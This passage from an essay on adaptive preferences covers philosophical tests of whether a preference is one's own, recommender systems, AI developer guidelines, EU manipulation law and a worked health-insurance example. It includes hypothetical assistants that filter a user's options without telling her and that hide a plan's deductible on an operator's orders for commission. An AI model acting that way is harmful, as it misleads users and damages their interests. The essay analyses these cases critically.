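John Christman judges whether a preference is a person's own by how it developed. Mele (1993) quotes his conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. A desire is a person's own if she didn't resist its development while paying attention to it, or wouldn't have resisted if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance also must not result from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. The Deferential Wife may fail this test if her upbringing discouraged her from questioning it.

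But someone can object to how she came to want something and still be glad she wants it. Suppose a father bullied his daughter into swimming. As an adult she loves it but thinks he behaved terribly. She resisted at the time, so Christman's conditions imply that her love of swimming isn't her own, which is hard to believe.

Christman's later version handles the swimmer's case better. Quante (2012) explains in *Autonomous by default* that, on this version, the preference is hers unless she would feel alienated from it after sustained reflection on its history, meaning that she couldn't make it part of an acceptable story of her life. She could fit it into such a story without forgiving her father.

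Quante complains that Christman doesn't make clear how much alienation is too much. If only deep alienation counts, the test excludes little more than cases of severe inner conflict. If milder unease also counts, the test becomes almost as demanding as requiring wholehearted approval, which Christman wanted to avoid.

### Was the influence hidden?

The third test is whether the influence was hidden from the person or bypassed her judgement. Colburn discusses a cinema that flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, too briefly for anyone to notice. People in the audience then want ice cream and assume they want it because it is nice.

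Colburn calls an influence covert if it explains a preference only as long as the person doesn't know about the influence. He doesn't count every unnoticed influence as covert because that would rule out far too many preferences, since people rarely consciously decide even to become hungry. The influence on the fox is covert because he can't go on believing that the grapes are sour while accepting that his only reason for thinking so is that he can't reach them. Character planning, such as setting out to like blackberries, passes the test because the person knows what she is doing.

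This definition does not rule out every harmful influence. Vasanti could have understood how poverty and custom had shaped her expectations and still had nowhere to go. Colburn claims only that a preference must be free of covert influence to be one's own and leaves open whether that is enough.

It can also be hard to tell whether an influence is covert. In the experiments with biased writing assistants, warning people about the bias didn't reduce the shift in their opinions, which seems to show that the influence didn't depend on secrecy. But someone can know that an assistant is biased and still believe that it hasn't affected her, so she doesn't know the real explanation of her opinion.

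### Who checks the reflection?

The first two tests depend on the person's own verdict, and the third usually involves telling her about the influence and seeing how she responds. Her upbringing or her feed may also have shaped that verdict and response. If we ask her whether her reflection is sound, her answer is another verdict that needs checking, and so on without end.

The usual response to this regress is to set conditions on the reflection, such as that nothing distorts it. Christman does this, partly because he recognises that conditioning can survive a person's discovery of it. But someone then has to decide what counts as distortion, and it can't simply be the person whose judgement is in doubt. Checking whether the preference fits with her other values doesn't solve the problem either, because, as Christman points out, manipulation could produce an entire life that is perfectly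 coherent.

Quante suggests a more practical approach, "default-and-challenge", in which we treat a person's preferences as her own unless we have a specific reason to doubt that they are. This keeps the regress from casting doubt on every preference, though it doesn't show that anyone's reflection is free of influence. For a curated menu, a specific reason might be evidence that the curator hid good alternatives or gave false information about them.

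### In defence of adapting

Adapting to one's options is often sensible. A runner who injures her knee and comes to prefer rowing has adapted to what she can do, and it would be odd to insist that she really prefers running. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many supposed cases of sour grapes are rational preferences worth pursuing. In his view, an adaptive preference is rational if the person would endorse it on reflection, even if she never reflects.

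This is close to the first test, so the Deferential Wife is a problem for Bruckner too. He admits that some reflection is not enough, and that requiring full information about every alternative would be too demanding. That leaves the difficult question of how much a person needs to know about the options missing from her menu.

Serene Khader's 2011 account relies on a modest view of what people need to flourish. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that people can have adaptive preferences and still be autonomous. An aid worker can therefore say that a preference is bad for a woman without denying that it is her own.

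The encyclopedia also describes Uma Narayan's discussion of the Sufi Pirzadi, a community in India whose women live in relative seclusion and veil in public. They recognise that seclusion limits their education and movement, but they value the standing that veiling gives them. Treating them as dupes would ignore that they have weighed the benefits against the drawbacks, although they did so within limits they didn't set. The options available can leave people badly off even when their preferences are fully their own.

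### What twelve seconds of viewing can't show

A recommender that learns only from behaviour doesn't collect the information any of these tests require. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown imagines a user who skips one video and then stops on the next for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos, or he may have found this one eye-catching but think watching it is a waste of time. He may have hated it, or his spouse may have been talking to him. In each case the system records the same twelve seconds and will probably recommend similar videos.

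Brown concludes that recommenders give people more chances to act on desires they would rather not have, which makes their actions diverge from their second-order desires. Brown calls this "volitional misalignment by design".

This shows that a recommender can treat a lapse as a wish, but not how often that happens. Brown cites an experiment by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, in which people could set limits on their phone use that they couldn't easily override. Without being paid to, 78% set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Many people evidently spend more time on their phones than they endorse, but the limits don't show which videos they would rather have watched.

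Brown also thinks recommenders can help people discover what they want. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept suggesting series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. The recommendations prompted her to consider the question, but she answered it herself, so their influence on how she saw herself is no reason to think the conclusion wasn't her own.

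A user can also draw the wrong conclusion from what she is shown. In another of Brown's examples, Farah, a progressive Muslim woman, sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she is behaving like a conservative and starts seeing less of her conservative relatives. The system may have chosen the posts only because of where she lives. She endorses her decision, but it rests on a mistake that an explanation could have prevented.

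Brown therefore wants recommenders to ask users what they want and to explain their recommendations. He recognises that these aims can conflict with discovery. If House had chosen everything in advance, she might never have asked for the playlist.

### A year of vegetarian restaurants

A hypothetical diner shows how the tests can give different results. She used to eat meat several times a week. A year ago she asked her assistant for a vegetarian restaurant because a friend was visiting. Since then it has shown her only vegetarian restaurants, without telling her it was filtering the options, and she now prefers them.

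This could have happened in at least two ways. She may have come to love the food, or she may have assumed the assistant was showing her the best restaurants in town. Suppose that in either case she would have turned off the filter if she had known about it.

| Test | She has come to love the food | She thought these were the best restaurants |
|---|---|---|
| Does she endorse the preference now? | Yes | Yes, until she learns about the filter |
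| Would she have let it develop? (Christman's earlier version) | No | No |
| Can she accept it as hers, knowing its history? (his later version) | Yes | Probably not |
| Did she know about the filter? | No | No |
| Can the preference survive her finding out? (Colburn's version) | Yes | No |

If she loves the food, her taste for it seems to be her own, despite the two "no" answers in that column. Those answers are better understood as complaints about the assistant, since she can be annoyed that it never asked her and still book the same restaurant for Friday. If she merely trusted the selection, her preference depends on a false belief. She never fully endorsed it, because full endorsement requires relevant information.

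If she had asked for the filter because she wanted to eat less meat, she might have seen the same restaurants and developed the same taste, but this would be character planning, and she would pass all five versions. Colburn allows that she could even ask for help from someone whose methods she can't see, since she would have made the important decision herself.

Even a preference that is fully her own doesn't justify keeping the filter. She may prefer vegetarian food in general and still rate one fish restaurant above anywhere she has eaten this year. Her bookings can't show this, because the filter limited where she could book. The assistant could tell her about the filter and show her every kind of restaurant for a few months. If she went back to eating steak, that wouldn't prove her taste for vegetarian food had been false, since the new menu would influence her too, but she would at least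 be choosing with both kinds of restaurant in view.

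## Rules for systems that narrow people's options

For a year, the diner's assistant filtered her restaurant options without telling her. Whether it broke any rules depends on who built it and where she lives. Some AI developers publish documents describing how their assistants should behave. These documents apply to everyday shortlists, but each company wrote its own and can rewrite it. The European Union also has laws against some forms of manipulation, which carry large fines but apply to far fewer cases.

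### Reliance that a person would endorse

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants its Claude models to have. One passage uses almost the same test as endorsement. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to encourage excessive reliance on itself, but considers reliance acceptable if it is the kind "that a person would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. But if she has said she wants to become a better programmer, she might not endorse having Claude write it for her.

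A person who asks for three options out of fifty relies on Claude to discard the other 47. She would presumably endorse the selection only if she accepted Claude's reasons for discarding them. Claude should therefore look for the purpose of her request and any standards she hasn't mentioned, without assuming too much about what she "really" wants. It should interpret the request neither too literally nor too liberally. In Anthropic's example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several words to choose from.

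Anthropic wants Claude to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but to avoid needless questions on simple tasks. It generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, so it sets no fixed point at which Claude must ask before narrowing a list. This flexibility helps Claude handle many kinds of request, but makes it hard for a user to tell whether a particular shortlist met the standard.

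Anthropic lets operators, the companies that build products with Claude, restrict what Claude does, often without giving a reason. An insurer could tell Claude to discuss only its own plans, but it could not use Claude to deceive customers, pressure them with false urgency, or withhold information in ways that damage their interests. Claude should also be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so a customer who asks the insurer's assistant for the best plan on the market should learn that she needs to look elsewhere.

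A harder case is a travel site that tells Claude to list its partners' hotels first. The site has an obvious business reason, and a traveller may lose little if the hotels are good. Claude would have to judge when favouring the partners starts to harm the traveller's interests.

### Showing the user what the assistant has assumed

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company revised on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists its five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Under the revised spec, models should help users make their own decisions and pursue their own goals. OpenAI had described a similar aim for an earlier version in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, where it wrote of "avoiding steering users with an agenda" while working to understand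 their goals.

The revised Spec includes an example close to a request for a shortlist. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model that helps someone compare job offers may use priorities she mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it shows her these assumptions and lets her correct them. If she asked for three jobs out of fifty, the model could tell her that it had left out shift work because of what she said last spring, just as the diner needed to be told about her vegetarian filter.

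The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the model should also check with a person who might not endorse her request on reflection, or who might want an opportunity she hasn't considered. Suppose she asks for the three cheapest flats, and the fourth costs $5 more a month but has no damp. Under this rule, the model should probably mention the fourth. When a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover the likely meanings.

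thezvi complains that many of the new examples have answers that were never in doubt, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The job example seems open to this complaint, since few people would object to seeing the assumptions. It is harder to know what to do when a shortlist depends on a dozen assumptions and explaining them would take longer than reading about the jobs.

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. In Cahyono's tests, both the Claude and GPT models sometimes chose for the user without explaining the trade-off.

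### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025. The ban on manipulative techniques applies only if a case has all of these elements:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
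- As a result, someone takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Ordinary curation would rarely meet all four conditions. An assistant that leaves a restaurant off a list isn't necessarily using a manipulative technique, even if the diner would have chosen that restaurant. The Act's preamble says that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

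The assistant that secretly promoted sponsored books in Salvi and colleagues' experiment comes closer to breaking this rule, but ending up with a slightly disappointing novel is not significant harm. Because the rule requires such harm, a curator can create a selection gap for millions of people without breaking it, as long as each of them loses only a little.

It is less clear how the word "purposefully" applies to a recommender that has learned to influence people because doing so increased clicks. The ban covers effects as well as aims, and according to the preamble, nobody has to intend the harm. But a regulator would still have to show that the system used a manipulative or deceptive technique, which may be difficult if it only chose which videos to show.

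### Deceptive interfaces and feeds without profiling

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act bans online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. Unlike the AI Act's ban, Article 25 doesn't require significant harm.

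Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies only to online platforms, which the law defines as services that store information users provide and make it available to the public. That definition doesn't obviously cover a private conversation with an assistant. Article 25 also excludes practices that EU consumer law or data protection law already covers. A shop's misleading shortlist would therefore usually fall under consumer law, which bans shops and comparison sites from hiding that a seller paid for a higher place in their search results.

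Article 38 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling, which roughly means using personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's interests. They can still offer an ordinary personalised feed alongside it. The article doesn't require the alternative to be the default or to match what users endorse. A feed ranked by a user's own values might not qualify as the alternative if the platform had to profile her to produce it.

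In October 2025, a court in Amsterdam ruled against Meta in a case brought by Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. Facebook and Instagram users could choose a feed that didn't rely on profiling, but the apps later switched them back to the profiled one. The court ordered Meta to make the option easy to find and to keep the user's choice in place. The ruling was preliminary, and Meta said it would appeal.

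In December, the European Commission fined X €120 million for several breaches of the Act. One was the deceptive design of its blue tick, which suggested that X had verified an account when anyone could pay for the tick.

Neither decision depended on which posts the algorithm selected. The Dutch case is closer to the problem of curated menus, because Meta's apps overrode a choice that users had already made. But a user who kept the chronological feed could still see posts from accounts she had found through the algorithm, as happened in the experiment on X.

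### Better off by whose judgement?

Anthropic's test of what people would endorse resembles a standard in *Nudge* (2008), where the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that a nudge should make choosers better off "as judged by themselves". A pension default meets this standard if the employees consider themselves better off, whatever their employer thinks.

Robert Sugden argued in 2017 that this rule is hard to apply. If a cafeteria customer's choice between cake and fruit depends on which is displayed first, the person arranging the food has to infer which one she would judge better, and then steer her towards it. She may well say that she ought to eat more healthily, but that doesn't mean she wants the cafeteria to act on it.

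Sunstein replied in 2018 that many cases are easier than this. A driver who uses satellite navigation already knows where she wants to go, and some people know they lack self-control and welcome help. He accepted that the standard is less decisive when people have no preference beforehand, or when the nudge produces their eventual preference. An employee might be content with whichever of two pension funds she ended up in, so asking her afterwards wouldn't show which one should have been the default.

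Sugden would rather give people opportunities than steer them towards preferences that someone else has inferred. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that it is good for a person to be able to get whatever she turns out to want, even if her wants are inconsistent. In the simplest version of his idea, one menu offers at least as much opportunity as another if it contains every option on the other. A curator can check this without knowing anything about the person's tastes. Browser choice screens fit this approach fairly well, since they offer people several options without assuming which one they want.

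Under the simple rule, a shortlist of three options with a link to the other 47 offers as much opportunity as the full list of fifty, whether the three are the best or the worst. Sunstein's standard can distinguish a good shortlist from a bad one, but it depends on the chooser's judgement, which the shortlist may have changed. For example, the tenant who rated her flat 5 when she moved in and 8 a year later would rate the assistant differently at those two times.

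Sugden's objection is weaker when someone asks for a shortlist, because she has invited some steering, as the driver did. But she wants it to serve her own purposes, and the assistant still has to find out what those are. A link to the full list would let her check whether the assistant's guess about them was right.

### One request for health insurance

Suppose a woman asks an assistant to shortlist health insurance plans, and fifty are available. Each plan pays all her medical bills above a deductible, the amount she has to pay herself each year. Her total cost for the year is

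12 × monthly premium + the smaller of her bills and the deductible

The table shows four of the plans, with invented numbers.

| Plan | Monthly premium | Deductible | Total cost with $500 of bills | Total cost with $8,000 of bills | Covers her doctor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 | $6,000 | $4,100 | $9,600 | No |
| B | $450 | $1,500 | $5,900 | $6,900 | No |
| C | $520 | $500 | $6,740 | $6,740 | Yes |
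| D | $470 | $1,500 | $6,140 | $7,140 | Yes |

She wants to keep her doctor, and in most years she has few bills. On reflection, she would rate A at 3, B at 5, C at 7 and D at 9, and none of the other plans higher than D. She hasn't told the assistant any of this.

The quickest answer to read is a single plan. The assistant might assume that a good year and a bad year are equally likely and recommend B, which has the lowest average cost of the four, at $6,400. Her selection gap is zero, because the menu has only one plan, but her omission gap is 9 − 5 = 4 points. She may not discover the problem until she tries to book an appointment. The assistant also has the most influence here, since it has decided that only cost matters and guessed how likely she is to fall ill. If she had asked it to just pick one, she might endorse handing over the decision, but she would still need to know about those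 assumptions.

Instead, the assistant could offer three plans and explain how it chose them. It would list A for the lowest premium, B for the lowest average cost and C for the lowest cost in a bad year. It would add that it hasn't checked which doctors the plans cover and that it has left out 47 other plans. Reading this carefully might take five minutes. If she skims it and takes B because it looks like a sensible compromise, she has a selection gap of 2 points and an omission gap of 2. If she notices the remark about doctors, she can ask about hers and find D.

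The explanation gives her a chance to notice what is missing, but it also influences her. Three reasons that are all about money suggest that people ought to compare the options on money. Knowing the criteria may not protect her from this influence, just as warnings about bias didn't protect people who wrote with autocomplete.

The third approach is to ask what matters before showing any plans. The assistant could ask which doctors she wants to keep, what treatment she expects to need and how large a bill she could afford. This might take ten minutes if she has to look up last year's bills, and she would have to share private information about her health. With good questions, the assistant would find D and leave no gap. But it could still miss D if it asked only whether she preferred a low premium or a low deductible, because she could answer truthfully and never think to mention her doctor.

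Combining the last two approaches seems best for most people. The assistant could ask one question whose answer would change the shortlist, then show three plans with its reasons for choosing them. Here, asking about doctors would rule out A and B. Researchers could test this by letting real customers choose a plan from the shortlist, then showing them the other 47 with the same information and counting how many want to switch.

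All this assumes that the assistant is trying to help her. Suppose the company running it earns a commission on A and tells it to hide the deductible. If she chose A, in a bad year she would pay $2,460 more than with D and lose her doctor. Anthropic's rules would forbid this, because withholding the information would damage her interests. In the EU, it might also break the AI Act's ban, since the assistant would be deceiving her into a decision that could cost her thousands.

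Now suppose the assistant belongs to an insurer that sells only A, B and C. It describes all three accurately and tells her that it can't compare other companies' plans. She chooses C, the best of the three by her own standards, and doesn't look further. C scores 2 points below the plan she would most endorse, but the insurer has probably complied with every rule described here.
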